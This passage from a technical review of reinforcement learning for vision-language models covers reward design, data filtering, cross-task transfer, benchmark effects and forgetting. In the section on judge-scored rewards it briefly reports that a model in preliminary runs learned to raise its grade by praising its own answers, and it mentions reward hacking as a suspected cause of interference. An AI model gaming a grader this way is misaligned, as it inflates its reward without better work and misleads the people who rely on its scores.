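| Design critique | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

More recent papers keep this division. *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that recent models often combine verifiable rewards with rewards from preference models, and *Visual-RFT++* (2026) uses rules to reward detection and classification.

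Some researchers now generate checkable questions instead of searching for them. *Trace* (Alam, 2026) argues that a shortage of training data that is broad, exactly verifiable and reproducible has held back this kind of training for vision. Alam's program first creates a description of a scene, then derives both the picture and the correct answer from it, so the answer key is exact. The program offers 1,000 tasks in 11 visual domains. Training on 64,000 generated examples raised the average score across 24 outside benchmarks by 3.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and by 4.1 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. This method removes the shortage for any question whose answer a program can compute from the scene description, such as "How many blue circles are there?" It can't produce an answer key for questions of taste, such as "Is this layout attractive?"

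The table shows which tasks receive a reward, but not how much of the training each one gets. Vero's developers published their full mixture. Alibaba and Zhipu say they fixed their proportions after trial runs, but do not give the numbers. The developers of leading closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini do not disclose even the list of tasks. No published evidence shows whether they rely on checkable questions as heavily as the open recipes do or pay for large amounts of human grading on open-ended requests.

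### Neither too easy nor too hard

Even with a good answer key, a question gives GRPO no signal if the model always or never gets it right, so developers estimate the model's success rate on each question beforehand.

Alibaba had an early version of its largest Qwen3-VL model answer every multimodal question 16 times, and discarded the question if all 16 answers were wrong. It also removed whole data sources that showed little potential in trial runs. About 30,000 queries remained, including text-only ones. For each model it trained, Alibaba then sampled 16 answers to every remaining query and dropped the queries with a success rate above 90 percent, meaning at least 15 correct answers.

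Discarding every question that the large model fails in all 16 attempts throws away many that it could occasionally solve. A question that the model gets right 5 percent of the time has a 44 percent chance of 16 failures in a row.

Discarding questions that the model fails on every attempt removes those with wrong answer keys, because a wrong key makes every correct attempt fail. But it also removes questions whose keys are too narrow. If the stored answer is "Seagull" and the model correctly answers "herring gull" all 16 times, the question is discarded as impossible. A skill whose correct answers vary in wording will lose more questions this way than one whose answers are numbers.

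Xiaomi used the same 90 percent limit, and also removed questions that a model could answer without the image. Zhipu adjusts the selection during training instead. It sorts questions into difficulty levels, using the success rates of several models and human ratings, and then draws more often from the middle levels. Fixed selections go out of date quickly: in a Zhipu trial, the model was answering more than half of all prompts with over 90 percent accuracy after only 200 steps. To keep enough useful groups in each update, Zhipu samples extra questions by a factor of

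1 / (1 − share of groups that are all right or all wrong)

If 60 percent of the groups were unanimous in the previous round, the factor is 2.5. (Zhipu smooths it over several rounds.)

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar filter in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*. They sampled eight answers to each question from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model and kept the question only if at least one answer got no credit on an essential criterion. Unlike Alibaba, they kept questions that the model always failed.

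| Training set | Questions before the filter | Questions kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViRL (the data behind VL-Rethinker) | 38,870 | 9,551 | 25% |
| OpenMMReasoner | 74,145 | 26,070 | 35% |
| DeepVision | 92,491 | 55,550 | 60% |

As models improve, a developer needs harder questions that still have answer keys. These are available in mathematics, where competition and university problems go far beyond what current visual sets contain. Xiaomi added text-only mathematics because most of its visual questions were at school level. It is less obvious where to find photographs that are harder to describe, or how to tell that they are harder. Measuring their difficulty by success rate would require a judge to score each description and someone to pick the score that counts as success.

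### Benchmarks need answer keys too

Developers test the trained models on benchmarks, which they also choose partly for having checkable answers. Sarch and colleagues assembled 30 benchmarks for Vero, and one requirement was "reliable ground-truth labels". The requirement is sensible because a benchmark with unreliable labels can't show whether a model improved. But it also means that a skill without checkable answers is likely to be missing from both the training and the test.

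Captioning and instruction following make up one sixth of Vero's training samples but only three of its 30 benchmarks. Those three test multimodal chat, instruction following, and verifiable instruction following, and none is devoted to describing images. A ten-point drop in all three scores would lower the overall average by only one point. Alibaba's main comparison for Qwen3-VL is similar. It has more than 60 scores, with three under "alignment" and none for captioning, although captioning was one of the tasks in General RL.

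The benchmarks researchers use can then affect which data they choose next. Sarch and colleagues chose equal shares because that mix gave the highest benchmark average. A dataset that improved descriptions but raised no benchmark score would look worthless in such a comparison.

Xiaomi reports something similar from an earlier stage of training. It found that its rich caption data improved generalization and output quality, with advantages "not always fully reflected in evaluations on existing, specialized benchmarks", but it gives no figures for this.

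Xiaomi also tried to measure what the benchmarks leave out. It collected real user prompts, had GPT-4o choose between different models' answers, and converted the results into Elo ratings. Reinforcement learning raised MiMo-VL's rating by about 22 points, equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons with the version before this training. The prompts mixed reasoning, image understanding and work with screens, so the rating doesn't show whether the model's descriptions improved.

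## What training on one kind of visual task does to the others

To find out how a reward for one visual skill affects the others, Sarch and colleagues trained a separate model on each of the six categories of the Vero training set and tested it on all six. They used 100,000 samples for each model, each sample once. They also trained a model on a mixture of all six categories with the same total number of samples, so any advantage it has comes from the variety of the data and not the amount. They ran the experiment on two starting models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

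### One category at a time

The largest losses by far were in the captioning and instruction-following category. Training on any one of the other five categories lowered its score on both models.

| Training data | Category tested | Change, Qwen2.5-VL | Change, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one category except captioning | Captioning and instruction following | −15.8 to −35.5 | −6.9 to −13.9 |
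| Spatial tasks | Science and mathematics | +3.5 | +6.6 |
| All six categories, same total | Each of the six | +0.3 to +4.2 | +1.9 to +5.2 |

Each figure is a change from the model's score before training, so these are declines, not just smaller gains. Qwen2.5-VL started at 64.8 on captioning and instruction following, so the worst of these runs left it at about 29.

Training only on captioning and instruction following also lowered Qwen2.5-VL's other five scores, by 2.1 to 7.7 points. A judge model scored most of the answers in that run, so judge-scored rewards can erode other skills as program checks can, and concentrating on one kind of task seems to be harmful in itself. These losses are not directly comparable with the larger losses in captioning because the scales differ. A chart answer is usually right or wrong, whereas a judge can give a correct description a low grade for being too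 short.

Grounding, counting and search was the other fragile category. On Qwen2.5-VL, its score fell by 3.2 points after training on charts, 3.3 after science and mathematics, and 4.3 after spatial tasks. On Qwen3-VL, training on other categories lowered it by 0.8 to 5.1 points. Programs can score all of these skills, so even a checkable skill can decline when training rewards only other skills. Formatting may account for part of the loss, since a model trained only to write single numbers and letters may produce fewer valid boxes.

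Some training improved performance on other kinds of tasks. Training on spatial tasks raised scores in science and mathematics, and training on science and mathematics raised Qwen3-VL's score on charts and text by 3.6 points.

The mixture improved every category on both models. With equal shares, it contained only about 16,700 captioning and instruction-following samples, of which a judge alone scored about 11,100. On Qwen2.5-VL, that was enough to turn a loss of at least 15.8 points into a gain.

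### Lost skill or a changed form of answer

If a model scores lower on open requests, it may have become worse at noticing and describing what is in a picture, or it may still have that ability but answer every request with a word or a number because short answers earned the reward. In either case, a person who asks for a description of a photograph might get only the word "beach", but a habit of answering briefly should be much easier to correct than a lost skill.

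Sarch and colleagues ran ablations on Qwen2.5-VL that help distinguish the two. They first trained it on the other five categories, 500,000 samples in all, with the answer format of earlier visual reasoning work, in which the model puts its answer in a marked section after its reasoning. The score for captioning and instruction following fell from 64.8 to 26.8, and the model gave terse answers to every kind of request. The format helps explain this. If the whole answer section must exactly match the stored answer "Seagull", then "This is a seagull" is marked wrong, so training discourages full sentences.

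Next, they added a prompt that asks for a conversational answer that makes sense without the reasoning. For questions with a short, definite answer, the model also puts that result in a special notation, which it omits for open-ended questions. A program can check the marked result alone, so the model isn't penalized for the sentence around it. With this change, the score was 47.7. Finally, they added the captioning and instruction-following data, with a judge model grading the open answers, and the score rose to 70.6.

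| Training of Qwen2.5-VL | Captioning and instruction following |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 64.8 |
| Five categories, answer in a marked section | 26.8 |
| Five categories, with the new prompt and notation | 47.7 |
| Six categories, with the new prompt and notation and a judge for open answers | 70.6 |
| Six categories, with a mathematics checker for every answer | 34.3 |

The new prompt and notation recovered 20.9 of the 38 lost points without any open-ended training data. Since the training questions stayed the same, more than half of the loss depended on the answer format. The terse model may still have lost some of its descriptive ability. Vero uses the prompt during both training and testing, and writing sentences throughout training may preserve abilities that a model writing single words gradually loses. Giving the terse model the new prompt only at test time would have shown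 whether it still had those abilities.

The remaining 17.1 points are harder to explain. One reason to suspect habit again is that this kind of training does not seem to harm recognition. When Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL on the same five categories, its score on knowledge and recognition rose by 1.8 points. A model that has become better at answering questions about the objects in a picture can probably still recognize them when asked for a caption.

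However, describing a picture requires choosing what to mention as well as recognizing what is there, and none of the other five categories gives practice in choosing. A model might name every object in a street scene correctly and still have become worse at picking out the one that matters, such as a child about to step off the curb. The three benchmarks in this category don't measure selection separately, so the ablations can't show whether it declined. A researcher could test for a decline by asking the trained model specific questions about whatever its captions left out, or by retraining it on a few hundred open requests. If its captions recovered almost immediately after retraining began, the model had probably kept the skill.

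The run in which Math-Verify scored every answer included the open-ended samples in its training data, but the score still fell to 34.3. A new caption almost never matches the stored one word for word, so nearly all captions presumably tied at 0 for accuracy. Including open requests in the training data therefore isn't enough to protect the skill, and the reward also has to be higher for good answers than for bad ones. This run doesn't show whether the model lost the skill or changed the form of its answers, because either would lower the score.

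A judge model produced some of these scores, which matters most for the gain from 64.8 to 70.6. When a benchmark needed a judge, Sarch and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which had also supplied the training reward, or Qwen3-VL-32B if the judge had to see the image. The trained model may have learned to write answers that Qwen3-32B scores highly as well as answers that are better. In preliminary runs, it learned to raise its grade by praising its own answers.

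Scores on the three benchmarks also rose by very different amounts. In the finished Vero model based on Qwen2.5-VL, the score rose by 13.0 points on MM-IFEval, which tests verifiable instructions, by 5.4 on MIA-Bench, which also tests instruction following, and by only 3.7 on MM-MTBench, which tests chat about images. There is therefore strong evidence that judged training prevents a collapse, but much weaker evidence that it improves open answers beyond their starting level.

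### How reasoning changes with the task

Answer format does not easily explain some of the transfer results, such as why spatial training helps with mathematics, so Sarch and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models write before answering. They trained Qwen3-VL for 1,000 steps on each category and measured the average length of its reasoning on held-out questions from the same category.

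| Category | Average reasoning length in words |
|---|---|
| Spatial tasks and actions | 1,983 |
| Charts and text | 1,593 |
| Science and mathematics | 1,576 |
| Captioning and instruction following | 414 |
| Grounding, counting and search | 125 |
| Knowledge and recognition | 76 |

The tasks themselves must account for much of this range. The spatial category includes jigsaw puzzles and game boards, where the model has to keep track of many pieces, while naming a bird takes little explanation. Since the comparison leaves out the starting model, it doesn't show how much of the difference came from training.

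The reasoning lengths still match the transfer results. The two clearest gains, from spatial tasks to mathematics and from mathematics to charts, both involved categories with long reasoning. Grounding has short reasoning, and its score fell after training on any of those three. A model that has learned to write 2,000 words about a jigsaw puzzle may also write at length when asked to locate a camera in an image, and the extra text could cause it to misplace a box it would otherwise have placed correctly.

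Sarch and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind, in which each category trains its own way of reasoning and that way suits other categories poorly. To look for such differences, they had Qwen3-32B read the reasoning of each trained model on questions from all six categories and mark which of 34 behaviors were present. These are the most distinctive behaviors for models based on Qwen3-VL:

| Training data | Behavior | Share of answers with it | Average across categories |
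|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | Going back after an unproductive step | 48% | 27% |
| Grounding, counting and search | Assessing its own knowledge | 49% | 73% |
| Spatial tasks and actions | Extracting visual information first, then reasoning | 84% | 73% |
| Charts and text | Going through the image region by region | 74% | 68% |
| Captioning and instruction following | Mental imagery | 64% | 57% |
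| All six categories | Choosing an approach to suit the task | 80% | 71% |

Some of these differences are large, but they can't establish a cause, and Sarch and colleagues call the analysis descriptive. The results for Qwen2.5-VL also fit poorly with the idea that differences in reasoning caused the losses. Models trained from it went back after an unproductive step in only about 1 percent of answers, whatever their training category, compared with 12 to 48 percent for Qwen3-VL. They evaluated their own work in 10 to 19 percent of answers, compared with 46 to 94 percent. Reasoning varies more on Qwen3-VL, so if it caused the losses, they should be larger there, but the captioning losses were more than twice as large on Qwen2.5-VL. The two starting models differ in other ways too, but for captioning at least, the form of the answer looks like the better explanation.

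A finer analysis by Sarch and colleagues has a similar limit. They extracted short descriptions of skills from the reasoning and trained a simple classifier to guess which category each description came from. It was right 77 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent by chance. But the descriptions include phrases such as "apply triangle angle sum" and "compare axis ranges", so the classifier could often succeed by recognizing the subject. The mix of skills also differed when models with different training answered questions from the same category, which is more informative because the subject was the same for all of them.

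### A second test with generated puzzles

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with *Gym-V*, a collection of 179 visual environments that each generate new puzzles and use a program to check the answers by fixed rules. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on one category of puzzles at a time. They tested only on two environments held back from each category, so even a model's score in its own category came from unfamiliar kinds of puzzles. The first row below gives the starting scores out of 100, and the other rows give the changes after training.

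| Training data | Algorithms | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 3.6 | 31.6 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 36.7 | 7.5 |
| Algorithms | +0.9 | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 |
| Cognition | +2.2 | +16.7 | +3.2 | +0.5 | +5.8 | +4.7 |
| Geometry | −1.1 | +4.6 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.9 | −3.4 |
| Graphs | +0.1 | +8.7 | +2.8 | +0.1 | +8.4 | +3.5 |
| Logic | +2.3 | +11.0 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +9.0 | +3.0 |
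| Puzzles | +1.9 | +8.5 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +9.9 | +6.9 |

In Gym-V, 25 of the 30 results on categories other than the one used in training are gains. These results are much more favorable than Vero's, as one would expect if Vero's worst losses came from a mismatch between short, checkable answers and open-ended ones. Gym-V has no captioning, so a model trained on one of its categories doesn't have to change its style of answer as much for another.

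Two other differences weaken the comparison. Four of the six categories started below 8 points, so their scores had little room to fall. Puzzles, for example, lost nearly half of their starting score after geometry training, a drop of only 3.4 points. Meng and colleagues also kept the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which Vero omits. That penalty may have protected skills outside the training category.

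Some of the gains may come from general skills rather than visual ones, such as working through a puzzle step by step or giving the answer in the required form. Every kind of training raised the scores in cognition and logic, and in algorithms, graphs and logic, the best result came from training on a different category. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports similar transfer on text-only puzzles, where training on logic improved results in cognition by 13.3 percent and training on games improved results in algebra by 21.8 percent.

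Training on geometry helped the other categories least. Meng and colleagues suggest that many geometry questions ask for a single quantity, such as the area of a shape, so the model can learn to read off an answer without the step-by-step simulation that algorithmic tasks require. They did not test this explanation. They also rank the categories by the sum of the gains each one produced, and conclude that varied categories such as cognition transfer most broadly. However, the sum includes the gain in the training category itself. Cognition comes first with 33.1, but 16.7 of that is improvement in cognition. Without gains in the training category, algorithms would come first with 27.8, cognition would fall to fifth with 16.4, and geometry would still be last.

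Meng and colleagues repeated the test with four games that take many moves, training on one and testing on all four. Training on any of the other three raised the score in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, from 0.3 to between 26 and 45. When the model was tested on a game it had not trained on, its score fell in only one of 12 cases. Training on FrozenLake lowered the score in 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, by 2.7 points. Meng and colleagues think the model learned cautious, local moves that work badly in a game where each move rearranges the whole board.

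Transfer is also uneven outside reinforcement learning. *Understanding Task Transfer in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning three open models on one perception task at a time from a set of 13, including depth estimation and object counting. The fine-tuning improved performance on some of the other tasks and worsened it on others.

### How much a mixture can fix

Gym-V's transfer test has no run that mixes the categories, so it can't show whether a mixture would have prevented the losses from geometry training. Sarch and colleagues tested mixtures in more detail. They trained Qwen3-VL on the five categories other than captioning in different proportions and measured the gains over the starting model:

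| Shares of the training data | Charts and text | Science and mathematics | Spatial | Knowledge | Grounding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +8.6 | +6.2 | +5.6 | +1.8 | +5.6 | +5.8 |
| Larger for categories with low accuracy | +6.8 | +6.5 | +4.3 | +2.4 | +5.2 | +5.2 |
| Larger for categories with large images | +7.0 | +5.3 | +4.1 | +1.4 | +6.2 | +5.2 |
| Larger for categories with long reasoning | +7.5 | +6.4 | +4.5 | +1.7 | +3.8 | +4.8 |
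| Equal, without knowledge | +6.4 | +6.5 | +4.8 | +1.9 | +4.7 | +4.9 |

Equal shares gave the best average, but the differences are small and some are odd. When spatial tasks got a larger share because of their low accuracy, the spatial score improved less than it did with equal shares. Leaving out knowledge and recognition tasks did not hurt the score in that category, but the gain on charts shrank by 2.2 points. Recognition practice might help with reading charts, but these results could also reflect ordinary variation between training runs. The experiment also covers only mild changes in proportions, since the largest share in the unequal mixtures was 1.6 times the smallest. The evidence for including many kinds of tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for giving them exactly equal shares.

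Sarch and colleagues scored three Vero models on a chart test, a counting test and an instruction-following test as training on the mixture continued from 100,000 to 600,000 samples. All nine scores rose, by 4.3 points on average, though counting improved by only 1.6. For comparison, the choice among three training algorithms changed the average score by at most 0.4 points in a shorter experiment.

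Training on a broad mix of visual tasks can produce slightly weaker results in a skill than training on a narrower dataset that emphasizes it. Starting from Qwen2.5-VL, Sarch and colleagues trained models on Vero's data and on three earlier open datasets with the same settings. The model trained on Vero's data did best in five of the six categories and led by 13.7 points in captioning and instruction following. The exception was science and mathematics, where it scored 45.3, compared with 47.0 for the model trained on the dataset behind VL-Rethinker.

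Variety also helps when the training images are all synthetic. In Alam's work, training on 1,000 kinds of generated tasks raised average scores, with gains on 21 of 24 outside benchmarks for the 3-billion-parameter model and on all 24 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Those benchmarks test visual reasoning, so they give little information about open description.

Category averages can hide losses on individual benchmarks, however. Sarch and colleagues base their claim that mixing "eliminates" negative transfer on such averages. Their final model based on Qwen2.5-VL improved on 27 of the 30 benchmarks but lost 2.8 points on CountBenchQA, a counting test, even though its training included counting.

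In *MMVistaReason*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses on each of 15 benchmarks. They divided visual tasks into a real-world group (recognition, counting, spatial understanding and finding things on screens) and an analytical group (mathematics, science, logic and charts). After supervised fine-tuning, they used reinforcement learning to train one specialist model on each group and another model on both. They did this with models of 4 billion and 9 billion parameters. A language model scored every answer by comparing it with a stored one.

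| Training after fine-tuning | Real-world, 4B | Analytical, 4B | Real-world, 9B | Analytical, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 64.9 | 81.6 | 66.1 |
| Real-world tasks only | 82.7 | 64.3 | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Analytical tasks only | 79.2 | 66.6 | 81.6 | 68.2 |
| Both groups mixed | 80.6 | 65.1 | 83.0 | 66.6 |
| Distillation from both specialists | 82.0 | 66.6 | 83.8 | 68.1 |

On average, the specialists lost little on the other group of tasks, though the smaller real-world specialist lost 3.1 points on MMMU, a test of college-level questions. The mixed model improved on average in both groups but fell below its starting point on 7 of the 15 benchmarks at the smaller size and on 4 at the larger size. The biggest of these drops was only 0.7 points, so some may be chance. The more serious problem was that the mixed model gained less than each specialist did on its own group. At the smaller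 size, the real-world specialist gained 3.0 points on real-world tasks, while the mixed model gained 0.9. On analytical tasks, the analytical specialist gained 1.7 points and the mixed model gained 0.2.

The larger mixed model kept more of the specialists' gains, about half on real-world tasks and a quarter on analytical ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that larger models absorb mixed rewards better. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but if the trend continues, tasks may interfere with each other less in the largest models than in the small ones researchers usually study.

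Lin and colleagues got better results by training the specialists separately and then combining them through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The combined model starts from the fine-tuned version and generates its own answer to a question. At each point in the answer, the specialist for that kind of question supplies its probabilities for the next token, and training moves the combined model's probabilities toward them. Training therefore gives feedback on every token instead of one score for the whole answer. The combined model improved on all 15 benchmarks at both model sizes and kept most of the specialists' gains.

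In principle, a developer could add a third specialist for open description and combine it with the other two in the same way. Lin and colleagues did not try this. They removed questions with long or hard-to-verify answers from their reinforcement learning data, and none of their 15 benchmarks requires a caption.

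## What released models gained and lost

The experiments by Lin and colleagues and by Sarch and colleagues isolated the effect of each kind of training task. Released models usually learn from a larger mix of tasks, and few developers publish scores from just before and just after that training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL Technical Report*, published in June 2025, gives both sets of scores for MiMo-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 42 tests with images or video.

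### MiMo-VL-7B before and after

The table groups these tests by whether Xiaomi lists a program check for the skill in its reinforcement learning.

| Skill | Program check? | Tests | Average change | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing events in video | Yes | 1 | +11.5 | Charades-STA, 38.5 to 50.0 |
| Counting | Yes | 2 | +1.7 | CountBench, 87.0 to 90.4; PixmoCount, 79.4 both times |
| Boxes and points | Yes | 5 | +1.6 | RefCOCO, 85.7 to 89.6 |
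| Mathematics, science and logic with figures | Yes | 7 | +1.0 | MathVerse, 67.1 to 71.5 |
| Open-ended prompts | No | 1 | +7.5 | VibeEval, 47.2 to 54.7 |
| General questions about images | No | 14 | +0.7 | MMMU, 64.6 to 66.7 |
| Charts, documents and text in images | No | 7 | +0.2 | ChartQA, 92.9 to 91.7 |
| Questions about web pages | No | 2 | −0.6 | WebSrc, 96.5 to 95.3 |
| Questions about videos | No | 3 | −3.4 | Video-MMMU, 53.1 to 43.3 |

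The checked skills improved slightly more than the others. The median change was +1.2 points on the 15 tests of checked skills and +0.5 on the other 26, leaving out VibeEval. The largest gain was on Charades-STA, which reports the average overlap between predicted and stored time spans, nearly the same measure that Xiaomi used as a reward. The PixmoCount score did not change, so a reward for counting does not guarantee a gain on every counting test.

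The worst result was on Video-MMMU, which asks college-level questions about instructional videos and where the model lost almost a fifth of its original score. Xiaomi does not explain why. The model seems unlikely to have lost video understanding in general, because its score on Video-MME, a broader video test, rose by 0.5 points. It also seems unlikely to have lost subject knowledge, because its score rose by 2.1 points on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images.

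On CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers, MiMo-VL's score rose by 2.1 points on reasoning questions and fell by 0.2 on descriptive ones. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*. On two synthetic tasks designed to separate perception from reasoning, post-training improved reasoning substantially more.

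The pattern in MiMo-VL's scores suggests that training with program checks favors the skills those checks score, but it can't prove this. In the same run, Xiaomi also trained the model with a preference reward model on a broad set of requests about images and text. Some of those requests may have involved charts or videos, so skills without a program check may still have been rewarded. The preference model is also the most obvious explanation for the gain on VibeEval, where GPT-4o grades the answers. Xiaomi did not publish a run without the preference model, which would have shown what the program checks did alone.

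Most of the changes are small, so chance may also explain some of them. A score of 90 percent on a 500-question test has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The 1.2-point drop on ChartQA is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but the changes on Charades-STA and Video-MMMU are too large to dismiss as chance.

### Before-and-after scores from 2026

More recent work confirms the gain in grounding. *EGM* (2026) reports average accuracy on the RefCOCO family of grounding tests for three sizes of Qwen3-VL.

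| Model size | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 83.6 | 85.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 billion | 87.2 | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| 8 billion | 87.8 | 88.8 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning improves larger models less, mostly because they have fewer errors left to fix. It removed 28, 26 and 23 percent of the remaining errors at the three model sizes, and 27 percent for MiMo-VL on RefCOCO. Two developers with different starting models therefore got nearly the same proportional improvement, which makes the effect on grounding one of the better-supported findings here.

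*V-Rubrics* also reports gains on general image questions. GRPO with a reward only for the final answer raised an 8-billion-parameter model's MMBench score from 84.8 to 86.9 and its average on three versions of MMMU by 1.0 point. A version that also used rubrics gained another 2.5 points on the MMMU tests but scored 0.4 points lower on MMBench.

*WaferSAGE* (2026) gives clearer evidence of the gap between checkable and judged quality because it scores the same model both ways. The model analyzes defects on semiconductor wafers. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning raised its score under fixed rules from 0.403 to 0.449, a relative gain of 11 percent, but its score from a judge model barely changed, from 6.484 to 6.493. Fine-tuning had already raised the judge's score from about 4.0, so there may have been less room for improvement. Although the reward used rubrics and was designed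 for written analysis, it mostly improved what rules could measure. This evidence comes from one small model in a very narrow field.

### When tasks call for different answer lengths

Xiaomi found that a run trained on all tasks at once had difficulty matching, on individual tasks, a run trained on that task alone. The before-and-after scores don't show this shortfall, and Xiaomi gives no figures for it, but Lin and colleagues later measured a similar one.

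Xiaomi mainly suspects answer length. During reinforcement learning, answers to reasoning problems grew longer, while answers to grounding and counting questions grew shorter. These trends could conflict under GRPO, which gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the longest answers to a geometry problem are the correct ones, training reinforces everything in them, including phrases such as "let me check" that prolong the reasoning. Training also reinforces stopping early when the shortest answers to a grounding question have the best boxes. The same parameters control both habits, so each update can partly undo the other until the model learns what length suits each kind of question. Xiaomi also mentions reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) and differences in difficulty as possible causes, and was still investigating when it published the report.

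Other researchers have observed the shortening directly. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, rewarded a model for including a separate thinking section in every answer, even when the task was to locate an object. The section shrank from several hundred characters to a few dozen. In one late example, the model wrote only the box's four coordinates in its thinking section and then repeated them as the answer.

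Reasoning can still help with grounding. *EGM* reports that accuracy fell across model sizes and families when a fixed output format left the models no room to reason. But too much reasoning can do harm. *More Thought, Less Accuracy* describes "visual forgetting", in which a model relies less on the image as its reasoning gets longer and then fails basic recognition questions. A short explanation before a bounding box may be close to ideal.

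### Forgetting in models trained to reason

Interference makes gains smaller, but training can also push a skill below its starting level, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Phan and colleagues looked for it in models that other developers had released. They compared both versions of MiMo-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B with three variants trained for reasoning, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two such variants. They used six tests that require little reasoning:

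- A-OKVQA, which asks questions that need outside knowledge
- AesBench, which tests the perception of image aesthetics
- V*, which tests the search for details in an image
- VisOnlyQA, which tests the perception of geometric information in figures
- OCRBench, which tests text recognition
- R-Bench-Dis, which tests performance on distorted images

The reasoning variants of Qwen2.5-VL generally scored below their starting models on perception and robustness, and did so consistently on VisOnlyQA. Of the six benchmarks, AesBench is the most relevant to tasks that rely heavily on judgment, but Phan and colleagues plot its results on a radar chart without printing the values and don't discuss aesthetics separately. Their comparison therefore gives no usable figure for any decline in aesthetic perception.

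MiMo-VL stayed close to its starting model. Phan and colleagues suggest that Xiaomi's wide mix of rewards protected it. That is plausible, but MiMo-VL also had less to change, because Xiaomi had already taught it to reason at length in the last stage of pretraining. During that stage, its average answer on MMMU grew from 680 tokens to about 2,500. If learning to reason harms perception, the earlier of the two versions that Phan and colleagues compared may already have had much of the harm.

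Phan and colleagues do give scores for other released models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LISA measures how well a model locates an object from an indirect description. AI2D contains questions about diagrams, and MMBench contains general questions about images. The last row shows a model that Phan and colleagues trained themselves by reinforcement learning on about 70,000 reasoning questions.

| Model | LISA | OCRBench v2 | AI2D | MMBench | MathVerse |
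|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (starting model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 67.6 | 71.8 | 26.3 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 63.1 | 40.2 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 29.9 |
| OpenVLThinker-7B | 42.7 | 28.3 | 59.9 | 71.5 | 19.3 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 47.3 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| Trained on reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 40.7 |

All four trained models scored lower on LISA than the starting model, two of them by about 20 points. But some scores in the table clearly don't measure skill. Vision-R1 got 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing would do better, probably because the scoring program could not read the format of its answers. The starting model's scores have the same problem. Xiaomi lists 83.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AI2D, 16 points above the figure in the table. Some of the apparent gains from reasoning training may therefore come only from learning the expected answer format.

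The run trained only on reasoning questions gives better evidence of forgetting, because Phan and colleagues controlled the training and tested the model every 100 steps. The model's LISA score fell from 65.1 to 61.0 in the first 100 steps, then to 60.2, 59.6, 58.1 and 57.6. The total loss is 7.6 percentage points, or 12 percent of the starting score, though they describe it as 7 percent. Sarch and colleagues also found that training only on science and mathematics weakened grounding, though the effect was smaller.

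In this run, the model improved on seven of the nine tests. Its score on VizWiz, which uses questions from blind people, rose from 50.8 to 62.5. Scores fell only on LISA and OCRBench v2, and the drop on OCRBench v2 was less than a point. Reasoning training seems to have harmed the model's ability to place boxes precisely more than its general visual understanding.

More than half of the drop in the LISA score came in the first 100 steps, which could mean that the model quickly changed how it answers. The slower decline afterward looks more like gradual forgetting, but the scores aren't enough to tell the two apart. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) gives a clearer example of changed answers, though the training was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on a counting task, models that used to write normal captions answered caption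 requests with sentences such as "There are 2 boots in this image", which shows that they still recognized the boots. After further fine-tuning on questions about medical images, they wrote proper captions again.

This is close to the retraining test that could show whether Vero's terse models had lost the ability to describe pictures or just the habit, and the result suggests it was the habit. The recovery did not require captions in the new training data. These sample captions supplement the study's quantitative tests. But a model can return to full sentences without choosing what to mention as well as it did before.

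### Replaying old skills during training

To protect against forgetting, training often penalizes a model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. Phan and colleagues point out that training computes this penalty only on the current questions. If those are all mathematics problems, the penalty keeps the model's answers to them close to the original but does not directly preserve its ability to draw bounding boxes.

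Their alternative, RECAP, has two parts. The first, replay, mixes data for older skills into the new training. They combined the reasoning questions with box-prediction examples from RefCOCO, rewarded by IoU, and with text-reading examples that the model imitated. Each source was equally likely to supply the next example.

The second part adjusts how much each training objective counts. There were five: correct reasoning answers, box overlap, imitation of the text examples, and two kinds of formatting. For each objective, RECAP tracks the loss, a number that training tries to lower, over the last 20 steps. It then computes

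convergence rate = average loss in the earlier 10 steps / average loss in the latest 10 steps

instability = spread of the loss over all 20 steps / sum of the two averages

and makes each objective's weight proportional to

exp((convergence rate + instability) / 5)

RECAP scales the weights so that they average 1. Until it has 20 steps of history, all weights are equal.

Suppose the model has learned the answer format, so the format loss is flat and steady, with a convergence rate of 1 and an instability of 0. The loss for reasoning answers has also stopped falling, but it still fluctuates, with an instability of 0.3. These values are close to those Phan and colleagues report after about 100 steps. The reasoning objective then gets only exp(0.3 / 5) = 1.06 times the weight of the format objective. The formula also gives more weight to an objective whose loss is falling quickly, although Phan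 and colleagues describe it as favoring objectives that are slow to converge.

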